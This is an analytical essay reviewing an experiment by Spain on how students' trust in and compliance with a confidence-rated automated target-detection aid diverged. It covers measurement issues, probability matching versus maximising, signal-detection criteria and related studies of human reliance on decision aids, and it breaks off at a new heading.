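If the students were rating their trust that a target was present, much of the disconnect disappears. Trust and compliance were both lowest at 25% and highest at 75%, as they should have been. Shortly after describing the disconnect, Spain suggests that students may have used the base rate at each level as a guide, which would explain why their "diagnostic trust matched compliance patterns". He also concludes that participants matched both trust and compliance to the aid's confidence. These statements fit a disconnect only if "matched" means that trust and compliance both rose with the aid's confidence, though not by similar amounts.

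**Trust that the advice is useful** should be high at 25% and 75%, where the percentage favoured one answer, and low at 50%, where it gave students no help in choosing. The average ratings do not follow this pattern, because trust at 25% was slightly lower than at 50% and well below trust at 75%.

Among the study's limits, Spain noted that some students may have rated the aid's diagnostic ability in general instead of its diagnosis on that trial, or may not have connected the diagnosis with the percentage. Their ratings would then have changed little between confidence levels. This could make the overall rise in trust look smaller than it was, but it doesn't explain why nearly all of the rise came between 50% and 75%.

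### Answering "absent" can mean following the aid

The compliance measure has a similar problem, because it counts an "absent" answer at 25% confidence as non-compliance even if the student gave it because they believed the percentage. So lower compliance at 25% confidence than at 75% can mean that students were using the aid's information at both levels.

One way to measure compliance is to count how often students gave the answer that the percentage made more likely. They answered "present" on 75% of the trials marked 75% and "absent" on 64% of those marked 25%. The measure doesn't apply at 50%, where neither answer was more likely. By this measure, students followed the aid less at 25% than at 75%, which is consistent with their lower trust in it at 25%.

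Compared with the control group, the aid had more influence on students at 75%, the level they trusted more, than at 25%. The control group answered "present" about half the time. Students who saw 75% did so about 25 percentage points more often, and students who saw 25% did so about 14 points less often. The students' criterion also moved about twice as far from the control group's at 75% as at 25%.

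By Spain's reasoning, students should have used their own judgement at 25% and 50% confidence. At 50% they may have done so, since their compliance of 54% was close to the control group's rate. Only the result at 25% contradicts his prediction. But a student who saw "a target could be present" with 25% confidence, and thought the message was probably wrong, had a good reason to answer "absent". Distrusting the message would therefore have lowered compliance without any disconnect between trust and compliance.

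The compliance measure also partly reflects what students saw for themselves. More of the images marked 75% contained targets than those marked 25%, so even someone who ignored the percentages would have answered "present" a little more often on the 75% trials. If that person had the control group's sensitivity (d′ = 0.31) and no bias toward either answer, the difference would be about 6 points. The actual difference was 39 points, so what students saw can account for only a small part of it.

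### What remains of the disconnect

It is therefore easy to reconcile the results at 25% and 75%, but harder to reconcile those at 25% and 50%. Students' trust was almost the same at 25% and 50%, but their compliance rose by 18 points.

The two measures can be compared by subtracting 1 from each trust rating and multiplying by 25, which converts the 1-to-5 ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. Spain does not explain how he placed the ratings on his chart's 0-to-100 axis, and another simple method, multiplying each rating by 20, gives different numbers.

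| | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, with 1 as 0 and 5 as 100 | 37 | 39 | 52 |
| Trust, multiplied by 20 | 50 | 51 | 61 |
| Compliance (%) | 36 | 54 | 75 |

With the first conversion, trust and compliance are nearly equal at 25% and far apart at 75%. With the second, trust is 14 points above compliance at 25% and 14 points below it at 75%. Neither comparison means much, because a rating and a proportion have different units. Compliance of 50% means someone answered "present" on half the trials, but a rating of 3 does not mean they half trusted the aid or trusted it half the time. We also don't know whether moving from 2 to 3 reflects the same change in trust as moving from 3 to 4.

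Trust rises unevenly under both conversions. Under the first, trust at 50% confidence was 39, but it would have been about 44 if it had risen in proportion to compliance. On the original five-point scale, those values are 2.57 and 2.76, so the remaining disconnect is about a fifth of a point.

Trust rose by 0.42 more in the second step than in the first. This difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Spain did not test it, but the F values for the two steps indicate how much individual students varied. Even under the least favourable assumption about how the steps were related, 0.42 is nearly five times its standard error, the amount an average typically varies by chance.

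The unevenness could still come from the way students used the scale. Suppose they believed the percentages completely, but gave a rating of 3 or more only when they thought the message was more likely right than wrong. They would give low ratings at both 25% and 50%, and higher ones at 75%. Their belief that a target was present would have risen in even steps, like their compliance, but the first step would not have shown in the ratings. Participants' comments fit this quite well, since many said they thought the aid was wrong at both 25% and 50%.

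In other areas of psychology, researchers often find that a change in an experiment affects one measure more than another, and conclude that two separate processes are involved. *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* criticises this inference for assuming that equal changes in what people think or feel produce equal changes in each measure. The paper recommends state-trace analysis, which avoids that assumption, and reports that many apparent separations in studies of reasoning and category learning disappeared when analysed this way.

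State-trace analysis plots one measure against the other. If a single belief or attitude drives both measures, and each rises with it, the points should lie on a single rising curve, whatever its shape. With compliance on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis, the students' averages are (36, 37), (54, 39) and (75, 52). These points fit a rising curve, so one belief, such as how likely a target was, could have produced both the ratings and the answers. But two separate processes that both respond to the percentage could produce the same points, so the test can't establish that a single belief did.

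With the noisier images, students with the expert aid trusted it less, but their measured compliance was higher at both 50% and 75% confidence. A single curve on which compliance rises with trust therefore can't fit the results for both kinds of image. But the compliance measure includes students' general tendency to answer "present" with noisier images, so this doesn't show that they followed the aid more while trusting it less.

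### Averages can hide what individuals did

All these comparisons use averages across students, but the disconnect is supposed to occur within each person. The averages can be misleading because students may have understood the question differently.

The group's averages could be almost the same as in the experiment even if every student's trust had followed the aid correctly in some sense. For example, 20 of the 80 students might have rated their trust that a target was present, giving 2, 3 and 4 at the three confidence levels. Another 20 might have rated how useful the advice was, giving 3, 2 and 3. The other 40 might have rated the percentage itself, averaging 2.5 at every level. The group's averages would then be 2.5, 2.5 and 3.0.

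The actual students must have differed less sharply than the imaginary group. Spain's F value for the step from 25% to 50% implies that individual changes in trust had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 0.33, compared with about 0.71 in the imaginary group. A milder mixture of interpretations is still possible, with trust falling slightly at 50% for some students and rising slightly for others.

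Average trust and average compliance can also rise together without both rising in any one person. Between 50% and 75% confidence, average trust rose by half a point and average compliance by 21 percentage points, so the two seem to have moved together. But the averages would be the same if half the students had raised their trust by a whole point without changing their answers, while the other half had answered "present" 42 percentage points more often without changing their trust.

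A multilevel logistic regression could test for this. It predicts each yes-or-no answer and allows the effects of confidence and trust to differ between students. The aided students gave 11,520 trust ratings in total, each paired with an answer, so there should be enough data to estimate

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{present}_{ij}) = a_i + b_{i,k(j)} + g_i\,(T_{ij} - \bar{T}_i)$$

Here i is the student, j is the trial, and k(j) is the confidence level on that trial. The logit converts a probability into a number with no upper or lower limit. The term a is the student's general leaning towards "present", and b is the effect of the confidence level relative to 25%, where b is set to zero. T is the trust rating on that trial and T̄ is the student's average rating, so g measures whether the student answers "present" more often when their trust is above its usual level. If each student's compliance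 varies separately from their trust, b should stay large at 50% and 75% after the model accounts for trust, and g should be close to zero. A fuller version would also include image quality and whether a target was present, since both affected the students' answers.

Students rated their trust after answering, so they may have adjusted the rating to fit the answer. Someone who had just rejected the aid's message, for example, might have felt inconsistent giving it a 5. Such adjustments would make g larger even if trust had no influence on the answer, so a large g would be hard to interpret. A g close to zero would be good evidence of a disconnect, because it would have appeared despite the pressure to be consistent. Spain reports only separate analyses of trust and compliance, which cannot show whether a student's trust on a given trial was related to their answer.

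## Why might people trust an aid less when it reports low confidence?

Spain offers two explanations for his students' low trust at 25% confidence. They may have taken a low percentage as a sign that the aid was poor, or the wording may have made it hard to see that 25% was as informative as 75%. Many of their comments support the first explanation. But all the students saw the same wording, so neither their comments nor their ratings can rule out the second.

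### Analytic, analogical and affective trust

The first explanation draws on Lee and See, who describe three routes by which people come to trust something.

A person who decides analytically how much to trust an aid works out from experience how well it performs, and when. At its strictest, this means estimating the probability of each outcome and calculating what they stand to gain or lose. Lee and See doubt that people often go this far, since even expert decision makers seldom calculate consciously or compare every option.

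The analogical route takes less effort. A person puts something into a category, such as a respected brand, and trusts it as they would others of that kind. Reputation can work the same way. In an experiment that Lee and See cite, people responded more slowly to warnings when there were false alarms, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted the delay.

Trust can depend on feeling, through the affective route. Lee and See describe a gambling experiment in which healthy participants' skin reacted before they made risky choices. They had this reaction, and began to avoid those choices, before they explicitly recognised the risk.

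For Spain's students, the analytic route would have meant counting how often a target appeared at each confidence level. Feedback on a single trial couldn't show whether "25%" was accurate, because an image marked 25% may or may not contain a target. Students would have needed to keep three counts at once while searching noisy images, and even a careful count could have misled them at first. After eight images marked 25%, a student should have seen two targets on average, but if the order was random, about 7% of students would have seen four or more. By the end of a session, a student who kept count would have found the percentage accurate.

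A student taking the analogical route could assume, without any counting, that high confidence meant good diagnostic ability and low confidence meant poor ability, as they might with a person. Students' trust varied with the confidence percentage, so Spain concluded that they had made this assumption.

Before the experiment, Spain reasoned that people on the analytic route would trust every percentage and match their answers to it, while people on the analogical route would trust and comply more when the percentage was higher. Compliance should rise with the percentage on both routes, so his conclusion about which route people took depends on the trust ratings alone.

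He doesn't discuss the affective route when he explains these ratings, although his display may well have provoked feelings. The bar was yellow at 25%, orange at 50% and red at 75%, and since the colour always changed with the percentage, nobody can separate their effects. The results for the clearer images count against another possibility, that students came to like the confidence levels at which they usually won points. The average sensitivity and criterion values imply that students were right on about 70% of those trials at 25% confidence, 63% at 50% and 67% at 75%. Their average trust at those levels was 2.57, 2.63 and 3.15, so they trusted the aid least at the level where they did best.

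### Low confidence as a sign of a poor aid

In the final questionnaire, many students associated 25% confidence with poor diagnostic ability and 75% with reliable ability. This goes further than the comment that the aid was wrong at 25%, which was at least true of its message on most of those trials.

People seem to judge human advisers similarly. In *Trust, Confidence and Expertise in a Judge-Advisor System*, Sniezek and Van Swol (2001) studied pairs in which one person, the judge, makes the decision and the other only gives advice. According to Spain, participants asked an expert adviser for help, and trusted the advice more and followed it more often when the adviser was confident. *Trust is a two way street*, an article on what makes advisers persuasive, reports that judges' trust also predicted both whether they took the advice and how confident they felt after using it. Confidence,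 trust and compliance therefore tended to go together with human advisers.

People tend to think advice is more likely to be accurate when the adviser is confident and less likely when the adviser is unsure, a rule of thumb psychologists call the confidence heuristic. According to *Trust is a two way street*, they do this even though confidence has little or no relation to accuracy, and even when advisers exaggerate their confidence to gain influence. Suppose two advisers disagree about a true-or-false question, one claiming to be 90% sure and the other 60%. If each is right seven times in ten however sure they sound, siding with the more confident one gives no advantage, but someone using the heuristic will do it anyway.

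The heuristic would explain why trust was higher at 75% than at 25%, but Spain's aid, unlike a human adviser, could report confidence below 50% because it indicated a possible target even when a target was unlikely. An adviser choosing between two answers can't sensibly recommend one while being only 25% sure of it, because they would be 75% sure of the other and should recommend that. Their lowest sensible confidence is 50%, which means they have no idea which answer is right. A student who thought of the aid as a human adviser might therefore have taken 25% to mean something even worse than having no idea.

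Another difficulty is that the confidence heuristic is easiest to understand when people compare a confident adviser with a hesitant one, but each student used a single aid. That aid might display 25% for one image and 75% for the next, though its general ability couldn't have changed in between. The explanation works only if students judged its ability image by image, perhaps because they thought it could read some images better than others. This would have been reasonable for McGuirl and Sarter's icing aid, whose confidence was a prediction of its own accuracy.

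It is also uncertain how far findings about human advisers apply to machines. Lee and See describe an experiment in which participants running a simulated pasteurisation plant could hand over control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Participants who thought others saw them as untrustworthy were more likely to hand over to the supposed operator, but this made no difference when they knew the controller was a machine. Trust was also more closely related to the decision to hand over to the machine than to the supposed operator. People can therefore respond differently to identical help depending on who or what they think is providing it.

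The students judged the aid partly by its reputation, which is the usual form of the analogical route. Average trust in the novice aid at 75% confidence was 2.83, slightly above trust in the expert aid at 50% (2.77) and at 25% (2.67), so a poor reputation could roughly offset a high percentage. But students could have responded to the reputation and the percentage for different reasons, so this doesn't show that they treated the percentage as another sign of expertise.

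Trust was 0.58 higher when the aid reported 75% confidence than when it reported 25%, with both the clearer and the noisier images. If the percentage was an easy substitute for judgement, one might expect a larger difference with the noisier images, because students would depend on it more when they could see less. Spain and Bliss explained the effect of the expert description this way, since it increased compliance only with the noisier images.

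Spain also suggests that people rely on analogical judgements until they have enough experience to judge analytically. If so, the difference in trust between 25% and 75% confidence should have shrunk with practice, as students saw more evidence that the percentages were accurate. But with the clearer images, the difference was 0.56 in the first period and 0.55 in the last. The idea fits the expert and novice descriptions better, since their effect on the trust questionnaires did shrink. Students may have needed more than an hour to learn what the percentages meant, or they may have learned this without changing how they rated trust.

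### The wording of confidence below 50%

If the aid's percentages are accurate, "25% confident that a target is present" gives the same information as "75% confident that no target is present". Half the images in the experiment contained a target, so the odds were even before the aid gave any advice. A display of 75% made the odds 3 to 1 in favour of a target, and a display of 25% made them 3 to 1 against. The two displays were equally strong evidence in opposite directions, and only a display of 50% left the odds unchanged.

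Spain's instructions did not make this symmetry clear, because they described 25% only as "little evidence" of a target. Having little evidence that a target is present is different from having good evidence that it is absent. A security guard who looks through one window of a warehouse and sees no one has little evidence of a burglar. So does a guard who searches every room and finds no one, but only the second guard has good reason to think the building is empty. Students could have thought the aid at 25% was like the first guard, when it was closer to the second.

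The students with the novice aid had even more reason to think this. They had read that the aid's database was limited. A low percentage meant a poor match with that database, so the image might still contain an enemy that was missing from the database.

To support the wording explanation, Spain cites *Cross-Cultural Variations in Probability Judgment Accuracy* (Yates, Lee and colleagues, 1998). He says this research suggests that when there are only two possible outcomes, designers should display confidence only between 50% and 100%, because people misinterpret lower figures. But the paper, as its title indicates, is about how accurately people in different cultures judge probabilities. Judging a probability is a different task from reading one on a screen, so the paper supports the display rule only indirectly.

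Bagchi and Ince's experiments on forecasts are closer to the students' task, but their results are also consistent with both explanations. People may have trusted the 30% forecast less because they failed to convert it into a 70% chance for the other team, or because they took the low figure to mean the forecaster was unsure.

Spain proposes that a detection aid should state only the more likely outcome. Instead of reporting 25% confidence that a target is present, it would report 75% confidence that a target is not present. He thinks this might have helped students trust the aid appropriately, but he also raises the objection that people are "notoriously bad" at interpreting negative statements.

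His screen would have made the problem worse. It asked students whether they wanted to indicate that a target was present, so they would have had to answer "no" to agree with a negative diagnosis. But the objection is more to the word "not" than to the proposal. The aid could display "image clear, 75%", and the buttons could be labelled "target" and "clear", so that students could agree directly with either of two positive statements.

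The proposal doesn't say what the aid should display at 50%, where both outcomes are equally likely. "Can't tell" would be accurate and more helpful than a message that a target could be present. Difficulty with figures below 50% can't explain the low trust at 50%. Students may have noticed that the aid gave them no help at that level.

### Telling the two explanations apart

The students' comments can't show whether they misunderstood the 25% figure or understood it and took low confidence as a sign of low ability. The questionnaire asked whether they had a strategy for using the aid's advice and whether they were more likely to rely on it in certain instances, but not what they thought 25% meant. A student who had misunderstood the figure from the start could come to see the aid as poor for that reason, and would then write much the same comment as a student who had understood it. The students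 also wrote their comments after 192 trials, so they might have been making sense of their ratings in hindsight. Spain reports that "many" made these comments but not how many, and he doesn't match the comments to individual students' ratings.

An experiment that only changed "25% confident that a target is present" to "75% confident that no target is present" wouldn't distinguish between the two explanations either. Trust should rise under both, because the new message replaces a figure below 50% and also displays higher confidence. Designers could learn which message works better, but they couldn't tell why from this experiment alone.

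Researchers could also separate the explanations by showing everyone the same percentage but describing it to some people as the aid's confidence and to others as the chance of a target. They could then ask everyone how well they think the aid can judge that image. This question is clearer than "Do you trust the system's diagnosis?", which can mean several things. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

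| Message | If people read low confidence as low ability | If people misread figures below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% confident that a target is present | low rating | low rating |
| 75% confident that no target is present | high rating | high rating |
| 25% chance that a target is present | high rating | low rating |
| 75% chance that no target is present | high rating | high rating |

The third message matters most because it contains a low figure without describing the aid as unsure. The instructions would also have to change, since their wording, "little evidence that a target is present", could mislead people whatever appeared on the screen. The ratings could also fall in between, which would suggest that both explanations are partly right.

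A second experiment could test the confidence heuristic without using figures below 50%. The aid would indicate "target" or "clear" with either 60% or 90% confidence, but its advice would be right 75% of the time at both levels. If people still trusted the aid more at 90% after plenty of feedback, they would be responding to its stated confidence rather than its accuracy. That would show that the heuristic applies to automated aids, but not how much it contributed to the low ratings at 25% in Spain's experiment.

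Researchers could repeat the original experiment and ask students at the end how many of 100 images marked 25% contained a target. Spain asked his students to estimate only the aid's overall reliability, though he later suggested measuring trust for each confidence level both during and after the task. If wording was the problem, students who answer about 25 should trust the aid nearly as much at 25% as at 75%, and those who answer 50 or more should account for most of the difference in trust between the two levels. If students who answer correctly still think the aid is worse at judging images marked 25%, misunderstanding the figure could not explain their view.

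## Why might people follow the confidence level even when they distrust it?

The students trusted the aid less at 25% and 50% confidence, but their answers still followed the percentage. Spain suggests three reasons. The percentage may have served as a guide to how common targets were. Students may have copied that frequency in their answers and so lost track of how good the aid was. Or they may have seen little harm in following an aid they distrusted when a mistake lost them one point. He did not test any of these suggestions.

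### The percentage as a base rate

People can use a signal even if they distrust its source. A commuter may distrust her station's departure board, but if she has noticed that half the trains it lists as "delayed" are cancelled, she will take the bus when she sees that word. Similarly, a student could think the detection system was bad at reading images and still notice that targets were common on trials with a red bar and rare on trials with a yellow one.

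Students probably took the base rates mostly from the instructions and the display, rather than from feedback alone. With the clearer images, their answers at the three confidence levels were already far apart in the first period. If they had learned only from feedback, those answers should have started out alike and separated gradually.

The later periods fit less well, because compliance at 75% confidence fell towards the end, although students had by then seen more evidence that the percentage was accurate. Experience with an imperfect aid also doesn't always make people follow it less. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 participants do a tracking task while an automated aid helped them detect threats. Compliance, reliance and scores all rose with experience.

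The idea explains a disconnect only if students used the base rate when answering but not when rating their trust. That is possible, because a student can use the percentage as a label and still give the diagnosis a low trust rating.

A student who knows the base rate still has to choose how often to answer "present". If 75% of certain images contain a target, the student could answer "present" to every one of them. On average, students answered "present" to three quarters of them, as people do when they match probabilities.

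### Matching and maximising

Probability matching means giving each answer as often as it is likely to be right, while maximising means always giving the likelier answer. If a spinner has seven green sections and three purple ones, someone who matches will guess green on about seven spins out of ten, and someone who maximises will guess green every time.

Consider a student who can see nothing in the images and has only the aid's percentage to go on. At 75% confidence, the chances of a correct answer are

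$$P_{\text{match}} = 0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.625, \qquad P_{\text{max}} = 0.75$$

Matching does worse because the student can't tell which images are empty. The student answers "absent" at random, and three quarters of the images given that answer contain a target. The results are the same at 25% confidence, with "present" and "absent" swapped. At 50%, neither strategy helps.

Under Spain's scoring, the expected number of points per trial is twice the chance of being right, minus one. In a session with 24 trials at each confidence level, this gives:

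| Confidence | Matching: correct | Matching: points | Maximising: correct | Maximising: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 62.5% | 6 | 75% | 12 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 6 | 75% | 12 |
| Total | | 12 | | 24 |

The real students could see a little in the images, but this doesn't seem to have earned them many extra points. Judging by their average compliance and false alarm rates, they earned roughly 12 points per session from the trials marked 25% and 75%, about the same as someone matching without looking at the images. With the clearer images alone they earned about 18, still less than they would have earned by maximising without looking.

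### Is matching a mistake?

Psychologists have argued for decades about why people match probabilities when maximising looks obviously better. Barlow, Doan and colleagues (2025) describe two established explanations in *Probability matching and statistical naïveté* and add one of their own.

The first explanation is that people match because they are looking for patterns. If an ice cream truck usually visits the large park but goes to the small one every third week, someone who notices this should go to the small park on those weeks. Anyone testing such a pattern has to predict the less likely outcome now and then, so their guesses will look like matching. In an experiment by Gaissmaier and Schooler, people who matched when the outcomes were random were also more likely to find a pattern when one existed. Matching would then be a useful habit applied where it doesn't help. But Koehler and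 James found that people match about as often when they could not detect a pattern, so the search for patterns can't be the whole explanation.

The second explanation is that matching is the first strategy that comes to mind. Asked how many times to predict green, people answer the easier question of how many times green is likely to come up. Ellerby and Tunney, in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, also describe research suggesting that matching is instinctive. Barlow and colleagues report two findings that support this view. People match less when they play ten different games once each than when they play one game ten times, presumably because thinking about totals is then less natural. They also maximise more after an experimenter points out both strategies.

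Barlow and colleagues suggest that many people also don't realise that maximising pays better. They tested this in three online experiments with 907 Americans. Participants advised an imaginary contestant who had to guess the results of ten spins of a spinner with seven green sections and three purple ones. The contestant would win a quarter for each correct guess. Participants also estimated how many quarters other players would win on average by matching, by maximising, and by guessing each colour half the time. The correct figures are 5.8, 7 and 5.

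In the first experiment, participants who matched expected almost the same winnings from matching (5.87 quarters) as from maximising (5.98). Those who maximised expected 5.18 from matching and 6.86 from maximising. Only 31% of the matchers ranked all three strategies in the right order, compared with 76% of the maximisers. The second experiment gave similar results, although the proportion who maximised fell from 45% to 19% when participants typed totals for each colour instead of choosing a colour for every spin. Some of the maximisers in the first experiment may have clicked down one column to save effort. In the third experiment, maximising was more common among people who had estimated the winnings before choosing.

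Matching is a mistake on a random sequence because the player gets 1.2 fewer guesses right in every ten, but many people who match can't see that it lowers their score.

These explanations don't all fit the detection task equally well. Thinking in totals would have been harder for the students than for the spinner players, because the three confidence levels came up in random order and each image needed its own answer. If thinking in totals were the cause, one would expect the students to match less. Not knowing that maximising earns more seems a likelier reason. A student who thinks answering "present" three times in four earns as much as answering "present" every time has no reason to change, whether or not they trust the aid.

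### When people also have their own evidence

The students had an image to judge as well as a percentage, so those who answered "absent" at 75% confidence may have done so because the image looked empty, rather than guessing at random. A student's criterion sets how empty an image must look before they overrule the percentage. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the formula given earlier puts the best criterion at about −3.7 for someone with a d′ of 0.3 who sees 75% displayed. A student with this criterion would answer "absent" to fewer than one in 4,000 of the empty images, because the percentage is much better evidence than a glimpse of a noisy image. The students' actual criterion at 75% averaged −0.54.

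People who are better at the visual task (those with higher sensitivity) should overrule the percentage more often. The table shows the best policy for people of different sensitivity when the aid is 75% confident.

| Sensitivity (d′) | Best criterion | "Present" answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −3.7 | practically 100% | 75% |
| 1 | −1.1 | 89% | 78% |
| 2 | −0.5 | 79% | 87% |
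| 3 | −0.4 | 76% | 94% |

Only someone who can see nearly everything scores best by answering "present" on about 75% of these trials. For people who see as little as the students did, Spain's "optimal compliance" is a benchmark for matching the aid's confidence level and would not earn the most points. With the noisier images, students with the expert aid answered "present" on 82% of trials at 75% confidence. That was closer to the best policy than 75% would have been, although Spain describes it as over-compliance.

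The students' criterion of −0.54 would have been about right for someone with a d′ of 2, so they may have thought they could see much better than they could. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, tested the similar hypothesis that people neglect decision aids partly because they are overconfident in their own intuition. Their participants used five cues to decide whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide, and could look at the judgments of an equation that was right 77% of the time. In the detection task, overconfidence would explain why the students did not follow the percentage more closely, but not why they followed it as closely as they did.

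A cautious criterion can also look like matching. Someone with a d′ of 0.3 and a criterion of −0.54 will answer "present" on about 73% of the trials marked 75%, without trying to copy the frequency of targets. Healy and Kubovy (1981), in *Probability matching and the formation of conservative decision rules*, studied cautious criteria and matching together, using numbers instead of images.

The two processes differ in which images get the "absent" answers. If students had matched regardless of the image, they would have answered "absent" equally often to images with and without targets, and their sensitivity at each confidence level would have been zero. Sensitivity was well above zero with the clearer images, so those students were using what they saw. It was close to zero with the noisier images, so the averages there fit either process.

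Averages could also hide differences between students. If every student had a 75% chance of answering "present" on each trial marked 75%, their compliance rates would have had a standard deviation of about .09 over 24 trials, or .15 over blocks of eight. Spain reports a standard deviation of .22, so some students must have been considerably more likely to answer "present" than others.

### Matching with alarms and diagnostic aids

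In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), about 90% of participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were likely to be true. The other 10% responded to all of them or none. If responding to a false alarm and ignoring a true one are equally bad, responding to every alarm from a system that is right 75% of the time maximises correct decisions, so the minority may have had the better strategy.

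Spain interprets his own students' answers in the same way, and adds that matching may have damaged their trust. To judge the aid, a student would have to remember how often it was right, separately from how often their own answers were right. He cites Douglas Wiegmann's *Agreeing with automated diagnostic aids* (2002), in which people who matched could not accurately estimate the reliability of a diagnostic aid. Wiegmann attributed this to the effort of tracking the aid's accuracy and their own at the same time. People might also match because they are unsure how reliable an aid is and don't know what else to do.

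On this explanation, students misjudged the aid because they had followed its percentage, rather than distrusting it first and following it anyway. But if they were confusing the aid's record with their own, they should have trusted it most where they did best. With the clearer images, they did best at 25% confidence, yet trusted the aid least at that level.

The timing doesn't fit either, because confusion of this kind should build up over many trials, yet with the clearer images the difference in trust between 25% and 75% did not grow. A low rating need not mean a wrong estimate, though Spain takes the ratings as a sign that students could not estimate the aid's reliability at 25% and 50%. Many students may well have answered by matching, but matching is a poor explanation for how they rated the aid.

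### How efficiently people use an aid

According to Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, people in the alarm and diagnosis experiments matched when they had no access to the raw data. Participants in Bartlett and McCarley's own study did have access. They saw images of blue and orange dots, presented as samples of a mineral, and judged which colour was more common. The majority colour made up about 52% of the dots. An automated aid that was right 93% of the time gave its answer first, and then the image stayed on screen until the participant responded.

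In the first experiment, with 40 participants, the aid also displayed a number that was higher when its evidence was stronger. Participants were right on about 84% of trials without the aid and 90% with it. The aid raised their sensitivity (d′) by 0.48, but they would have done even better by copying it every time.

Bartlett and McCarley compared these results with seven models of how two judges, here a person and an aid, might combine their opinions. In the best model, the person weighs the strength of the aid's evidence against their own. In one of the least efficient models, the person settles each disagreement with the aid by a mental coin toss. The matching model is similar, but the person defers to the aid as often as the aid is right on average, in this case 93% of the time. The table shows how far the average d′ predicted by some of these models was above or below the participants'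 actual d′ in the first experiment.

| Model | Predicted minus actual d′ |
|---|---|
| Weighing both sources of evidence by their quality | +1.06 |
| Setting the best criterion after each verdict | +0.75 |
| Leaving the decision to whichever judge is better | +0.37 |
| Matching | +0.16 |
| Coin toss | −0.23 |

The matching model came closest to participants' performance, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance. But participants probably reached that performance some other way. If they had deferred to the aid on 93% of disagreements, their criterion would have shifted by about 4 between the aid's two verdicts. It shifted by 1.26, and the best shift would have been about 2.7.

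Several experiments have found similar shifts, in the right direction but too small. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes the supposed strategy as "sluggish" because people adjust their criterion to the aid's verdict, but not enough. Spain's students also changed their criterion far less than they should have, given how little they could see. A simpler explanation of their answers than deliberate matching may be that they partly adjusted to the percentage and otherwise relied on what they saw.

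The strength of the aid's evidence seems to have made no difference to participants. In a second experiment, Bartlett and McCarley showed only the aid's verdict, without the number. The aid then raised d′ by 0.55, slightly more than when it also showed the number. Their comparisons concern performance, so they can't show whether people who trusted the aid less also made worse use of it.

### When a mistake costs one point

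Finally, Spain suggests that the students may have distrusted the aid's message but followed it anyway, because they would lose only a point for a wrong answer. He contrasts them with a soldier who has to decide whether an object on a radar image is hostile.

The size of the stakes doesn't affect which answer is best, however. If every point had been worth 100 dollars, maximising would still have been the best policy. What matters is how costly a false alarm is compared with a miss. Let k be the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, and p the chance of a target. The best criterion is then

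$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(k\,\frac{1-p}{p}\right)$$

In the experiment, k was 1. If a false alarm meant firing at friendly soldiers and was three times as bad as missing an enemy, k would be 3. At 75% confidence, the expression in the brackets would then be 1 and the best criterion 0, so the student should judge by eye without favoring either answer. At 50% confidence, the student should almost always answer "absent".

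Distrust matters more when the two errors carry unequal penalties. Suppose a student doubts the aid so much that they treat "75%" as only a 60% chance of a target. If both errors are penalized equally, "present" is still the better answer based on the percentage alone, and a student who can see very little should give the same answer as someone who trusts the aid completely. If a false alarm is penalized three times as heavily as a miss, the chance of a target must be above 75% for "present" to be the better answer, so the doubtful student should answer "absent" unless the image strongly suggests a target. The scoring could therefore have let people follow the confidence level while distrusting it, but because the two penalties were equal, not because they were small.

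The scoring can't be the reason students trusted the aid less at 25% than at 75%, because they could gain and lose the same points at every confidence level. It doesn't explain matching either, since someone who cares about points should maximise. Students answered "absent" on most of the trials marked 25%, so they weren't just trying to find as many targets as possible, contrary to what Spain suggests at one point.

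In a third experiment, Bartlett and McCarley gave participants 5 points for each correct answer and took away 5 for each mistake. The aid raised d′ by 0.58, but participants still fell well short of what they could have achieved with the best criterion. This is a weak test of the effect of stakes because both kinds of error carried the same penalty and participants received a flat 10 Australian dollars, as in the first experiment, which had no points. An experiment that penalized false alarms more heavily for one group than for another, and asked both groups about trust, would be much more informative.

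### When there is little else to go on

People may also follow an aid they distrust because their own judgement may be worse. By eye alone, the students would have been right only about 56% of the time, so a student who believed that 60% of the images marked 75% contained a target would still do better by answering "present" to all of them. Students had to compare the aid with their own eyes to decide whether to follow it, but the trust question was only about the aid.

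If this is right, people should follow the percentage more when they can see less. Students with the expert aid shifted their criterion by 0.96 between 25% and 75% confidence with the noisier images, compared with 0.73 with the clearer ones, even though trust was lower with the noisier images. Spain found no such difference for the novice aid, so a lack of other information may matter more when the aid has a good reputation.

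The students also couldn't check the advice against the image. But people who can check may still follow bad advice. *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs* reports 300 diagnoses that optometrists made with the help of an AI system. The optometrists were right in 199 of the 210 cases where the AI was right, but in only 25 of the 90 where it was wrong. Some of their errors may not have come from following the AI, because the cases it got wrong may have been difficult for anyone. When the optometrists also saw how the AI had divided up the image, they were right in 30 of the 90 cases it got wrong, but in only 174 of the 210 it got right, so the extra information mainly made them reject good advice.

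## Do other experiments with automated aids find the same gap?

Most experiments with automated aids can't confirm or refute Spain's result, because they measure trust too rarely. Testing it requires a trust rating for each piece of advice, or at least for each confidence level, along with a record of what the person did. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), most studies measured trust with a questionnaire at the end of the experiment. Someone who followed the aid at 75% confidence and ignored it at 25% would give one trust rating covering both.

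The closest match to Spain's experiment is in Price's 2012 dissertation. She asked about trust after every trial, used the same three confidence levels, and included a group that received advice without a confidence level. Experiments with alarms have mostly measured trust in the whole system, or in all its alarms together, so they can't test Spain's result directly. In some, though, trust and behaviour diverged in other ways.

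### Choosing a prescription drug plan

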